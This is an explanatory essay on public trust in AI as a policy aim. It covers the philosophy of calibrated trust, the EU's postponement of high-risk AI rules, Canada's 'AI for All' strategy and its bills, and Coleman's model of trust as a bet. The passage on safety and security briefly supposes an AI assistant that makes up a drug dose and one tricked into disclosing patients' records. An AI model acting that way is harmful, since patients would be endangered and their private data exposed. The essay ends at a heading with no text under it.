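# Public trust in AI as a policy problem: safety, security and who shares the economic gains

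## What trust in AI means and how to tell whether it is deserved

Public trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is people's willingness to rely on an AI system, its maker or its regulator when they cannot check it themselves. Few people can do such checks. For example, a patient cannot inspect the software that read her scan, and a job applicant rarely learns how a program scored his application. Several governments, including Canada's, now name public trust as an aim of AI policy. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, identifies public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government AI projects it has reviewed (*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector*, 2026). Whether less resistance would be good depends on whether the systems and institutions deserve trust.

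### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude people hold, whereas a system, company or institution is trustworthy if it deserves reliance, whatever people believe about it. This distinction is standard in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* opens with it, and the British philosopher Onora O'Neill based an argument about public life on it.

O'Neill (2002) argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, an excerpt from her BBC Reith Lectures, that trust matters only where there are no guarantees, since someone with proof has no need to trust. People will therefore sometimes trust the wrong party, and the value of trust depends on who is trusted. She sums up the aim in her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives examples of both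 too much trust and too little. Investors handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and some parents refused the MMR vaccine and so exposed their children to measles. A policy of raising trust across the board would have helped the parents but ruined more investors.

An institution cannot pursue trust directly, because other people give it or withhold it. It can behave well and supply evidence of this that outsiders can use. For AI, that evidence is called assurance, and it can be an audit, a test result, a certificate or a legal duty. In the 2009 lecture, however, O'Neill observes that Britain spent twenty or thirty years tightening accountability while polls reported falling trust. She suspects that much of the new evidence was useless to the people it was supposed to inform. Her example is hospital consent forms, which protect the doctor from liability but which the patient cannot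 follow. The decline in the polls could have other causes, and she complains that hardly anyone has investigated it, but her explanation is plausible and applies easily to AI. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) makes the same point about software, arguing that people will either blindly accept or completely reject a perfectly safe system if nobody understands it.

### Calibrated trust

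Engineers came to a similar position by studying accidents. In *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that is still the starting point for later work on AI, Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust an autopilot but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

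Lee and See's cases show what goes wrong when people's trust in a machine does not match its reliability. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite error, rejecting automated controllers and losing their benefits. Lee and See call the pilots' error overtrust, and the mill operators' error is now usually called undertrust. Calibrated trust avoids both errors because it rises and falls with a system's reliability.

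Two further properties of trust in the review are resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes good systems from bad ones. When resolution is poor, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. For example, a driver whose trust is highly specific relies on lane-keeping software on a dry motorway but not in snow.

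### Whom people trust, and to do what

Philosophers usually describe trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. Much of the confusion in debates about AI comes from not specifying B or X.

Suppose a woman trusts the advice of a symptom-checking app because it was right about her last three complaints. She does not trust the company behind it, which she suspects of selling her health data, and she doubts that the government has ever looked at either. Her neighbour thinks little of such software and uses the same app only because a health regulator approved it. A pollster who asked both women whether they "trust AI" might record the same answer.

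Real users make similar distinctions. Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, interviewed 21 people who used health apps. Several did not care how an app reached its recommendation as long as the recommendation seemed reasonable, which is a judgement about the system. One said that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration gave them "a lot more trust". Opinions of the companies were mixed. One interviewee called large technology firms "reputable and reliable" but also complained that they make money from users' data and "none of the users receive it". The interviews show that ordinary users can make these distinctions without prompting from a theory, but not how common this is. The sample was small and young (those who gave an age were between 20 and 36), and the interviews took place in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT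 was released.

Flanders and Nungsari (2026), in *Conditional Values*, treat trust in a system's competence, in technology companies and in regulators as "not interchangeable". Some philosophers doubt that people can trust a system at all. On many accounts, reliance counts as trust only if it can be betrayed, and someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed but not betrayed. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal Trust and Distrust in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that AI systems can to some extent be parties to trust. Opinion data can be interpreted without settling this dispute, since survey respondents use the word "trust" for machines anyway, but the dispute still matters in practice. Angel (2026), in *The Legal Life of Trust*, objects that the phrase "trustworthy AI" makes trustworthiness a feature of the product and draws attention away from the corporation behind it and that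 corporation's power over the people who depend on it. This is a good reason to keep asking specifically about trust in the company and the regulator.

In AI policy, what people trust AI and those responsible for it to do falls under safety, security and distribution. Safety means that the system does no unintended harm. Security means that it resists misuse and attack, and that nobody uses it to attack others. Distribution means who gets the gains from using or selling AI: the extra profits, wages, lower prices and public revenue. Suppose a clinic installs an AI assistant. If the assistant makes up a drug dose, safety has failed. If a stranger tricks it into disclosing patients' records, security has failed. If it works perfectly, but the clinic cuts its receptionist's hours and the whole saving goes to the software vendor in fees, the receptionist still has a complaint about distribution.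 Perhaps the clinic does too, because a business that only uses AI can end up with much less of the gain than a business that sells it.

Safety and security are harder to separate than the clinic example suggests. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) distinguishes them by intent, treating accidents as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems, but notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under safety. Each also depends on the other. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) describes security as often a precondition of safety, since an attacker who gets past a system's safeguards can cause the harms those safeguards prevent. A poll respondent who calls AI "unsafe" may be thinking of either safety or security.

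### Three tests of whether confidence follows the record

Public confidence tracks the record of actual outcomes if it meets three conditions. It should be about as high as the outcomes justify, it should be higher for safer or fairer products, companies or countries, and it should change when the outcomes do. These conditions correspond roughly to calibration, resolution and specificity over time in Lee and See's review, applied here to a whole population instead of one operator at a control panel.

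The public can trust an AI system more or less than it deserves. Suppose three AI assistants answer questions about tax. Each year an auditor checks what percentage of each assistant's answers are correct, and a pollster asks the public to guess that percentage.

| Assistant | Correct, year 1 | Public's guess, year 1 | Correct, year 2 | Public's guess, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 75 | 95 | 75 |
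| B | 85 | 65 | 85 | 65 |
| C | 75 | 55 | 90 | 56 |

In year 1 the public ranks the assistants correctly, but its guess of each one's score is off by 20 points. In year 2 the makers of C fix most of its errors. C's score rises by 15 points but the public's guess rises by only one, so confidence fails the test of change. Confidence now fails on ranking too, because C has overtaken B and people still rank C last.

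If the guesses in year 1 had been 75 for A, 85 for B and 95 for C, the average guess would have been 85, the same as the average score. A poll about "AI tax assistants" in general would then make the public look perfectly calibrated, even though people would be relying most on the worst product. Most published polls are about AI in general.

The level test works in this example only because the auditor and the public count the same thing. A typical poll measures the percentage of people who trust AI, which does not correspond to any error rate. The right level of trust also depends on the stakes, since 95 correct answers in a hundred is plenty for film recommendations but alarming for drug doses. The ranking and change tests are often the only ones that real data allow, because ranking requires only an order and change requires only a direction. Distribution is harder to test because, although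 statistics can settle whether wages rose, people who agree on the figures may still disagree about what share would have been fair.

Change is the most informative of the three, because confidence can be at the right level by luck. A public that gives every product 85 out of 100 will be right about B without having learned anything about it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2020) defines trust in a system as warranted only if changing the system's trustworthiness would change the trust. If an engineer quietly made the assistant worse and its users never came to trust it less, their trust would depend on something other than the assistant's quality.

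The public can fail a test without being foolish. Philosophers distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, which is placed in someone who deserves it. Madoff's clients had evidence for their trust in the form of years of steady account statements, but he did not deserve it. Similarly, if nobody publishes assistant C's new score, it is reasonable to guess 56 from the old information, and the fault lies in the assurance system.

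### What each kind of study can show

Surveys show what people say about AI and how their answers differ between groups and over time, but the answers depend heavily on wording. Flanders and Nungsari analyse a question about whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which does not measure whether a respondent would use a given system or let it decide something. In the OECD's survey, about a quarter of respondents gave a neutral answer or "don't know" on government use of AI, and reporting only the share who are confident makes these people look like sceptics. People who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but high-trust countries are not reliably more hopeful than low-trust ones, so patterns among individuals cannot be assumed to hold across countries.

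O'Neill points out that people who tell pollsters they distrust an industry often keep buying from it when they could easily stop, and she takes the buying as better evidence of whether they trust it. Her reasoning applies only where people could stop. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 934 people in which those who used AI more often also trusted it more. The paper does not treat use as a measure of trust, since people also use a tool because it is convenient, because an employer requires it or because they have no alternative.

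Survey experiments can show cause. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different texts, so any difference in their answers must come from the text. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, participants who read that a medical AI device performed well had 48% higher odds of saying they would trust its results than participants who read that it performed poorly. So people respond to a performance record when they are shown one, at least while answering a questionnaire, but they may not come across such records in ordinary life. A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. For example, respondents choose between two invented AI laws that differ at random in cost, inspections and help for displaced workers. From thousands of these choices, researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Respondents don't have to live with what they choose,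 so the method is better at ranking features by importance than at predicting what people would give up for them.

None of these designs can show on its own that trust tracks trustworthiness, because they all measure only public opinion. Showing that requires comparing opinion with outcomes such as accident rates, audit results, security breaches or wages. Such comparisons seldom reveal why opinion and outcomes diverge, and the outcome data are also incomplete. O'Neill says of trustworthiness in general that those who lack it have every reason to hide the fact. A rise in reported AI incidents may mean that systems have become more dangerous, or that more companies have started to report.

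## Why governments made public trust an aim of AI policy

"Trustworthy AI" became an official phrase in April 2019, when a European Commission expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group wanted AI to be lawful, ethical and technically robust, and it listed seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy and accountability. These requirements concern how people build and run AI systems, so the public could still distrust a company that met all of them.

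The European Commission made an economic case for public trust in its White Paper of February 2020. It said a lack of trust was holding back the use of AI in Europe and proposed binding rules for high-risk systems, partly as a remedy. The first Trump administration preferred light regulation, but it too argued that the government's own adoption of AI would depend on public trust, so its executive order of December 2020 gave federal agencies principles to follow. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework lists the properties of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, security and fairness, and NIST expected public trust to grow as developers managed risks better.

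By then officials on both sides of the Atlantic argued that good practice makes AI trustworthy, that people then come to trust it, and that trust leads them to use it. This argument depends on people noticing the good practice. In O'Neill's account, accountability in Britain tightened for decades while polls reported falling trust, which is a reason to doubt that people will notice.

### Europe delays its rules for high-risk systems

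The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims both to encourage the use of trustworthy AI and to protect people from harm. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, including software for hiring, education or policing, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Among other things, companies must assess the risks of these systems and make sure a human oversees them.

Many of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a regulation called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed them. The law firm White & Case (2026), in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The firm says companies needed the extra time because many of the technical standards they must apply were still unfinished.

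In its statement *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, instead presents the law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". In 2020 the Commission had expected rules to increase the use of AI by making people trust it. Six years later the Council expected that postponing some of those rules would help innovation. Officials kept using the language of trust with which they had justified the rules, and did not describe the delay as a change of mind. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that businesses and citizens want "to be able to innovate and feel safe", as the trade publication Finance Connect reported, and she promised that simpler rules would not weaken safety standards. Malta's Ombudsman headed its summary of the Omnibus "renewed focus on responsible and trustworthy AI".

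The Omnibus kept the rules that the public is most likely to notice. Companies still have to tell people when they are talking to an AI, and a new ban, effective from December 2026, covers AI tools that make sexual images of real people without their consent. But most of the duties on software that scores job applicants, who would probably never see it in use, are delayed until December 2027. A government might make these choices to raise trust with as little effort as possible, or simply because it had no finished standards to enforce. The first reason would not easily explain why the Omnibus also widened the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor of general-purpose AI models, since that change is unlikely to win public favour. White & Case notes that the delay does little to reduce the work that companies must eventually do.

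### Canada's "AI for All"

Canada has argued more explicitly than most countries that trust is a means to AI adoption. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* calls trust "the north star" and argues that Canadians must learn to use AI to benefit from it, and that "to use it, they need to trust it."

Canada's government offers people two grounds for trusting AI, safety and a share in the benefits. Safety matters because nobody will adopt a technology that they think could harm their family. On the benefits, Carney asked in his launch speech, *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada's new national artificial intelligence strategy*, whether AI would improve the lives of all Canadians "or benefit only a few", and said that Canadians must be able to trust that they will share in them.

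Low trust and low adoption explain the urgency. An international study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries on trust in AI systems, and only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. The government wants 60% of businesses to have adopted AI by 2034 and hopes AI will add nearly $200 billion to the economy.

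These figures do not show that one problem causes the other. The government calls low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on adoption, but 78% of firms that do not use AI told Statistics Canada that they did not see how it would benefit the goods or services they provide. The strategy describes this as "a translation problem" rather than resistance, and certifying AI as trustworthy would not give these firms a reason to buy it.

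Individual Canadians don't fit the argument well either. The government ranks Canada 15th in the world for individual use of AI, at 37%, even though the country is near the bottom of another table for trust. The two tables may cover different countries, and letting a chatbot draft an email takes less trust than letting it decide on a loan. Still, many Canadians use AI despite the public's low trust in it.

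It is also uncertain whether low trust causes slow adoption or results from it. According to the strategy, low trust slows adoption, but in the press release for the launch, the Prime Minister of Canada warned that Canada's slowness to adopt AI "risks undermining public trust". Both could be true, but they would justify different policies. If people learn to trust AI by using it, free access to good tools might raise trust more than new laws would.

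The adoption target is also ambiguous. The 12% counts firms that use AI to produce goods or services, whereas the strategy's 2034 goal refers to businesses that "have adopted AI tools". Nearly half the owners of small and medium-sized businesses have already experimented with generative AI, so a later government that counted experiments as adoption could get close to 60% without much change in how businesses work.

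### What Canada offers in return for trust

To win trust, governments mostly promise laws, information or training. The main promises differ in how far they bind companies.

| Instrument | What it would do | Does it bind companies? | Money or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy bill (C-36) | Gives people a right to request deletion of their data; makes companies disclose automated decisions | Yes, with fines | Unlikely to be fully in place before 2028 |
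| Online safety bill (C-34) | Makes social media and chatbot companies act to reduce harm | Yes | Unlikely to be fully in place before 2028 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Studies risks and evaluates AI models | No | $50 million |
| Canada Trusted AI Certification | Helps buyers identify trustworthy products | No, it is voluntary | No date given with the pledge |
| National AI Literacy Initiative | Offers basic AI training to everyone | No | 1 million students and over 3,000 educators |
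| Jobs and placements for young people | Gives work experience related to AI | No | Up to 90,000 by 2031 |

The training could help people calibrate their trust, because the government wants Canadians to learn to judge an AI system's outputs and recognise its limits. People who learned this would trust some systems less. But training does not improve the systems. *AI strategy includes few measures to head off harms, critics warn* (Osman, 2026) quotes Helen Hayes, a fellow at Simon Fraser University, who points out that teaching young people how AI works does not address whether companies designed it responsibly.

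The pledges to share the gains are mainly about jobs, skills and help for small firms. The government wants productivity gains to flow "into paychecks, not just profits". Half of the 90,000 opportunities for young people would come through the Student Work Placement Program and Canada Summer Jobs, and small businesses would get help with finance and computing power. These measures could spread the use of AI widely, but they don't entitle employees whose work becomes more productive to any of the gains. A planned $500 million fund would buy stakes in Canadian AI companies. This might give taxpayers a direct share of profits, although the government presents the fund mainly as a way to finance those companies.

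In *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026), NUPGE, a federation of public employees' unions, argues that workers get a say over new technology through collective bargaining and complains that the government proposed nothing to strengthen labour law. NUPGE has an obvious interest in stronger unions, but the federal strategy does promise that workers will help shape how their employers adopt AI, and collective bargaining is one of the few established ways for them to do so.

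### The missing dates and details

On the day the strategy appeared, journalists criticised it as vague. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (The Canadian Press, 2026) called it "light on timelines and details". *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) contrasted its specific goals for jobs and adoption with the lack of detail on how the government would protect people. Taylor Owen of McGill University, who had served on the government's AI task force, told Osman that in its details the strategy was "an AI adoption strategy". He noted that the government could describe its plans for computing power almost to the dollar.

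The strategy's list of expected outcomes supports Owen. It includes numbers for jobs, economic growth, training and business adoption, so Canadians will be able to check in 2034 whether the government met its adoption target. It has no number for harms prevented or for trust, even though trust is supposed to be the constraint on everything else.

The government soon supplied some of the missing detail. It introduced the online safety bill on 10 June, the day after NUPGE complained that there were no timelines for legislation, and the privacy bill on 15 June. The online safety bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for users who talk of suicide or violence. Under the privacy bill, according to the Government of Canada (2026), a new regulator could issue binding orders, and the worst offenders would face fines of up to $25 million or 5%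 of global revenue, whichever is greater.

The broadcaster CKOM reported that the two laws were not expected to be fully in place before 2028, because the new regulator would take about 18 months to set up. It also found that the privacy bill does not mention "surveillance pricing", a practice the government had promised to tackle. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, planned to have the regulator define the term in guidance. *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit* (Osman, 2026) quotes Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, as saying that "the wild west is what is creating distrust". If he is right, the government is asking people to adopt AI at least 18 months before it can remove the cause of their distrust.

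Neither bill regulates AI systems in general. An earlier government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, with duties for "high-impact" systems, but the bill died in 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session, and Solomon promised not to reintroduce it. Solomon has said regulation should be "light, tight and right". Teresa Scassa, also a law professor at Ottawa, told National Magazine for its article *Canada's AI strategy* that the government had so far achieved only "light". The old bill might not have been much tighter. In the same article, technology lawyer Brent Arnold recalls that it left almost everything to later regulations, so companies could not have known whether they were complying.

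The law professor Michael Geist criticised the government from the opposite side. He accused it of "digital self-sabotage", arguing that badly designed internet rules would create new barriers to the adoption it wanted. Laws made in the name of trust can also slow adoption, whatever their effect on public opinion.

### Britain asks for trust with less new law

British governments have relied more on expertise and persuasion. After ChatGPT appeared, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute and hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, but it did not regulate the development of the most advanced models. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for the companies that develop them, but the legislation stalled.

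The UK government continued to push for adoption, and in January 2025 it published an AI Opportunities Action Plan with 50 recommendations. These included more computing infrastructure, access to public data and the removal of barriers to adoption, according to a summary in Just Security, a law and policy journal. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, then argued that the government should build public trust to speed up adoption. This is the Canadian argument, but with adoption more clearly the priority.

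The contrast with Canada is smaller than it looks, because Britain already had a modern data protection law and an Online Safety Act, whereas Canada's private-sector privacy law is more than 25 years old. Canada's bills would, in part, give Canadians protections that Britons already have. Neither country has a general law on AI, and both mainly rely on an institute to examine the most capable models.

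### The United States argues about the companies

In the United States, the argument in 2026 was more about AI companies than about a national plan to raise trust. National Magazine reports that an executive order from President Trump in 2025 made American dominance in AI the priority and dropped earlier plans for safety regulation. Several cities then blocked or stalled construction of data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. This is weak evidence of distrust in AI itself, because a resident may object to a data centre's use of water or electricity and still use a chatbot every day.

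Trust also became an issue in the campaign for November's midterm elections. In *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, Johnson (2026) wrote that most American voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to make decisions in society's best interests. A safer product might do little to change this, because the distrust is of the people who make AI.

It also affects how people interpret the same leaders' calls for regulation. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training of new models. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan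 "regulatory capture", a term for an industry gaining control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic along with everyone else, which counts against Sacks's accusation. But large companies can usually afford inspections more easily than small ones, so a rule that costs Anthropic money can still burden its smaller competitors more. The accusation is about motive. Whether or not it is true, a power to block dangerous training could make AI safer, and it could also be badly designed.

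### The dispute over trust as a means to adoption

Ignacio Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, raises a similar suspicion about the Canadian government's motives. He argues in the Canadian magazine Policy Options (2026) that the government designed its safeguards to make people feel safe enough to use AI, which is different from protecting them. For each safeguard, he asks whether it limits what a company may do or only lets people know what the company does.

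Much of the package looks weak by this standard. The certificate is voluntary and gives no information about products without it. The safety institute can publish a damning evaluation of a model but has no power to keep the model off the market. The privacy bill would require lenders to disclose when an automated system decided on a loan and would let applicants ask which data it used, but it would not restrict what the system may decide.

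Cofone finds a less obvious gap in the plan to restrain surveillance pricing, the practice of setting each customer's price based on what a company predicts she will pay. Even if a shopper refuses every request for her data, the shop can study thousands of other customers, infer what someone like her would pay, and raise her price. Rules about her own personal information do little to stop this, because the shop relies mostly on other people's data.

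Cofone's deeper worry is that if a safeguard is meant to reassure, the government has little reason to insist on it when it would slow down something harmful but profitable. The government's own actions lend some support to this view. The Government of Canada (*Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*) defended its online safety bill by stating that voluntary action by digital services had not kept pace with online harms. Yet it is creating a voluntary certificate for AI products and keeping a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies, which 46 firms have signed.

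However, Cofone goes too far in concluding that the strategy has no way to keep its promise of protection. Binding orders, fines of up to 5% of global revenue and a duty on chatbot companies to reduce harm would protect people as well as reassure them. Even disclosure can restrain a company if customers can leave or if journalists and courts take an interest. As Cofone says, disclosure helps least in decisions about loans, jobs and health care, because the people affected often can't go elsewhere.

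The government replies that it offers the safeguards in return for trust. Solomon told Osman that he was "extremely confident" the four digital bills before Parliament would protect children, personal information and privacy, and he described the new laws and their regulator as a comprehensive way to gain trust without unduly burdening companies. On this view, an economic motive does no harm, just as a food safety law passed to help meat exporters still keeps people from getting sick. Cofone concedes part of this, acknowledging that governments often promote useful protections by pointing to their economic benefits.

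The reply works only to the extent that people can tell protection from reassurance. If they can, a government that wants adoption has to make AI safer and spread the gains, because nothing else will win their trust, so its motives hardly matter. If they can't, a logo and a publicity campaign may work just as well and cost much less. A minister who cared only about adoption would then have no reason to do more, and even a sincere one would gain little extra trust by doing so.

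There is also a case for leaving some distrust in place, because it gives the public bargaining power. Arvind Gupta, a computer scientist on the Canadian task force, told Osman that public feeling about AI safety had changed while the government was preparing the strategy, and he thought this was partly why it took so long. During that time, Canadians learned that the perpetrator of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had exchanged worrying messages with ChatGPT. Gupta's impression does not prove that public unease helped produce the safety bills, but if it did, a campaign that restored confidence before the laws took effect would also remove some of the pressure to enforce them.

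Policy documents are good evidence of the reasons governments are willing to give in public, but poorer evidence of what ministers want, because a minister who cares mostly about children's safety may still talk about growth to persuade the finance department. Budgets and deadlines are harder to fake. The $50 million for Canada's safety institute is about 2% of the $2.3 billion in new and expanded funding that CKOM reports for the strategy. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the neglect of safety, since a law costs the treasury far less than a supercomputer. It is more telling that the strategy has a dated target for adoption but none for trust, because adding one would have cost almost nothing.

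This evidence cannot establish whether the safeguards will raise trust, or whether trust will raise adoption. Canada's ranking of 42nd dates from before the strategy, and the strategy's main protections will not be fully in force before 2028. To learn the protections' effect, researchers would need to measure trust before and after enforcement begins and compare Canada with similar countries that did not change their laws. Even a clear rise in business adoption would be hard to interpret, because Canadian firms were already planning to use more AI before the launch, with the share expected to reach 14.5% by mid-2026. Over the following years, they will also have subsidies, trained staff and better software.

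## Theories linking safety, shared gains and trust

Several theories of trust imply that Canada's two promises, of safe AI and of a share in its benefits, interact rather than address separate worries. According to these theories, people who expect to gain little from AI will want more proof that it is safe, or will believe less of the proof they get.

### Trust as a bet

The American sociologist James Coleman compared trusting someone to placing a bet. His essay *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, from the early 1980s, retells the story of a Norwegian shipowner who phoned a manager at the London bank Hambros because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000. The manager arranged the payment within minutes and without a contract, because he believed the shipowner was honest and could repay. He risked the bank's money for the sake of future business.

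Coleman's rule, which he restated in his 1990 book *Foundations of social theory*, is that someone who neither likes nor dislikes risk should rely on another person when

p / (1 − p) > L / G

Here p is the chance that the other person honours the trust, L is the loss if he does not, and G is the gain if he does. The condition is equivalent to p > L / (L + G).

Suppose the owner of a small shop is considering an AI bookkeeping assistant. It will bring in $10,000 if it is reliable and cost her $40,000 if it is not. She should use it only if she thinks it is more than 80% likely to be reliable, because 40 / (40 + 10) = 0.8.

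Coleman's rule can be extended to illustrate the effect of dividing the gain, which he does not address. Suppose the software vendor takes part of the gain in fees, leaving the shop owner a share s, while she still bears the whole loss. The chance she needs is then L / (L + sG).

| Share of the gain she keeps | Chance of reliability she needs | Risk of failure she can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 20% |
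| 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 25% | 94% | 6% |
| None | No chance is high enough | None |

The step from 80% to 94% cuts the acceptable risk of failure by more than two thirds, from 20% to 6%. The formula also gives the share of the gain she needs at a given level of safety. If she thinks the assistant is 90% likely to be reliable, she needs at least 44%, and if she thinks it is 99% likely, 4% is enough. Below 80%, even the whole gain would not persuade her. Sharing gains can therefore make up for some doubt about safety, but not for a belief that the product is dangerous.

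The owner's decision also depends on who bears the loss. If the law made the vendor pay three quarters of any damage, her loss would fall to $10,000, and she would need only 80% certainty even if she received just a quarter of the gain. Coleman distinguishes between advisers, who vouch for someone and risk only their reputation, and guarantors, who pay if things go wrong. An AI auditor is usually an adviser, whose certificate can raise the owner's estimate of p, while an insurer is a guarantor and reduces her loss, L.

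The rule is worse for the shop's human bookkeeper, who may lose his job if the assistant works well. He loses whether or not the assistant is reliable, so assurances of safety would give him no reason to welcome it.

James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that Coleman's rule takes p as given, without explaining how people form it, and ignores alternatives to trust such as monitoring and insurance. The shop owner could, for instance, have an accountant check the assistant's work every month. The gains and losses in the rule are also only what people perceive. Gabbay and Leenders, in *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust*, describe how recruiters for network marketing schemes tell stories that make recruiting friends and family seem a benefit rather than a drawback. A government could likewise raise trust in AI by talking up the gains without sharing any more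 of them.

### Unequal gains as evidence about motives

In the shop example, a smaller share changes how much safety the owner demands but not how safe she thinks the product is. A theory from management research suggests it could change both. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argue that people judge someone's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence at the task in question. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, "aside from an egocentric profit motive". Integrity, which includes fairness, means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable. A company that consistently pursued profit at all costs would still score badly on integrity unless the public approved of that principle.

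This matters for safety because outsiders have to rely on the company itself for much of the evidence. A hospital patient who reads that a diagnostic system is safe has to judge whether the maker would have told her about bad results. If she believes that the maker is keeping nearly all the money and doesn't care what happens to patients, she may conclude that it would not. Mayer and colleagues cite experiments from the 1950s in which people treated a motive to lie as a reason for disbelief. *Trust in motives, trust in competence* (Twyman, Harvey and Harries, 2008) describes a model of risk communication in which advice works only to the extent that people trust both the adviser's competence and motives.

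Suppose the shop owner is 70% sure that the assistant is reliable, and the vendor then announces that it is. A candid vendor would say so only if it were true, but a self-serving one would say so regardless. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the vendor is candid, the announcement should raise her confidence to 92%. If she lowers that chance to 40% because of the vendor's fees, her confidence should rise to just under 80%. With half the gain, she needs to be 89% confident to buy, so she would buy from the vendor she thinks is probably candid and turn down the other, although both made the same announcement about the same product.

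Unequal gains are a poor guide to whether a company will cut corners, because the temptation depends on the extra profit from breaking trust, not on total profit. A vendor that earns a lot from satisfied customers has more to lose from a scandal than one that earns little, so a large share for the vendor can even be a reason to believe its safety claims. People who take high profits as a sign of danger may be mistaken, but a theory of public trust still has to account for their distrust.

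Mayer and colleagues' account can also support the opposing view that safety and distribution are separate concerns. They hold that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently and that trust is specific to a task. The health-app user who thought technology firms reliable but resented their profits from users' data made this distinction. Outside assurance could also weaken the link between safety and distribution. *When does competence matter?* (2023) suggests that assurance from the situation may substitute for good character when people decide whether someone's competence is useful to them. For example, a patient who trusts the regulator may not care whether the manufacturer is greedy.

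Another limit of the theory is that Mayer and colleagues designed it for two identifiable parties in an organisation, such as an employee and a manager, who learn about each other's benevolence by working together. Most people never deal with the head of an AI company. The theory implies that integrity matters most before people have this personal evidence of benevolence, so fairness may matter more to the public than it does between colleagues.

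### Why trust falls faster than it rises

The American psychologist Paul Slovic studied how people judge the risks of nuclear power and found that bad news lowered their trust much more than good news raised it. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argues that this is partly because accidents and lies are definite events, while safe operation is mostly an absence of events. He attributes conflicts over risk to the workings of an open democracy and to technological and social changes that destroy trust, not to public ignorance.

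It can be reasonable for trust to fall faster than it rises. Suppose an AI system is either a good one that fails on one day in 1,000 or a bad one that fails on one day in 50, and a user thinks the two equally likely. Both kinds usually get through a day without failing, so one such day raises her confidence that the system is good only from 50% to 50.5%. A failure should lower it to about 5%, and she would then need about 156 days in a row without failure to get back to 50%.

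Existing opinions matter too. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), which reports two surveys on nuclear power and the food supply, found that both people's initial trust and whether the news was good or bad made a difference. A company that people already trust may therefore survive an incident that would ruin a distrusted one.

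Coleman attributes sudden losses of trust to how people learn from one another. In the sociology department at Columbia University in the early 1950s, professors had little contact with graduate students but talked about them constantly. One professor would praise a student on a colleague's word, and the colleague would take this as independent confirmation of their own opinion. The student's reputation rose steeply until somebody read a disappointing piece of the student's work, and then it collapsed throughout the department. Public confidence in an AI product that few people can assess could rise and fall in the same way even if the product did not change.

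Slovic's asymmetry concerns safety, but the same reasoning may apply to economic gains. A layoff of 500 people has a date and names, so it may be easier to notice than a slightly lower price for millions of customers. If people notice losses more readily than gains, they could come to think they have lost out unfairly because of AI, even where the gains are larger than the losses and widely shared.

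### Fair procedure and fair shares

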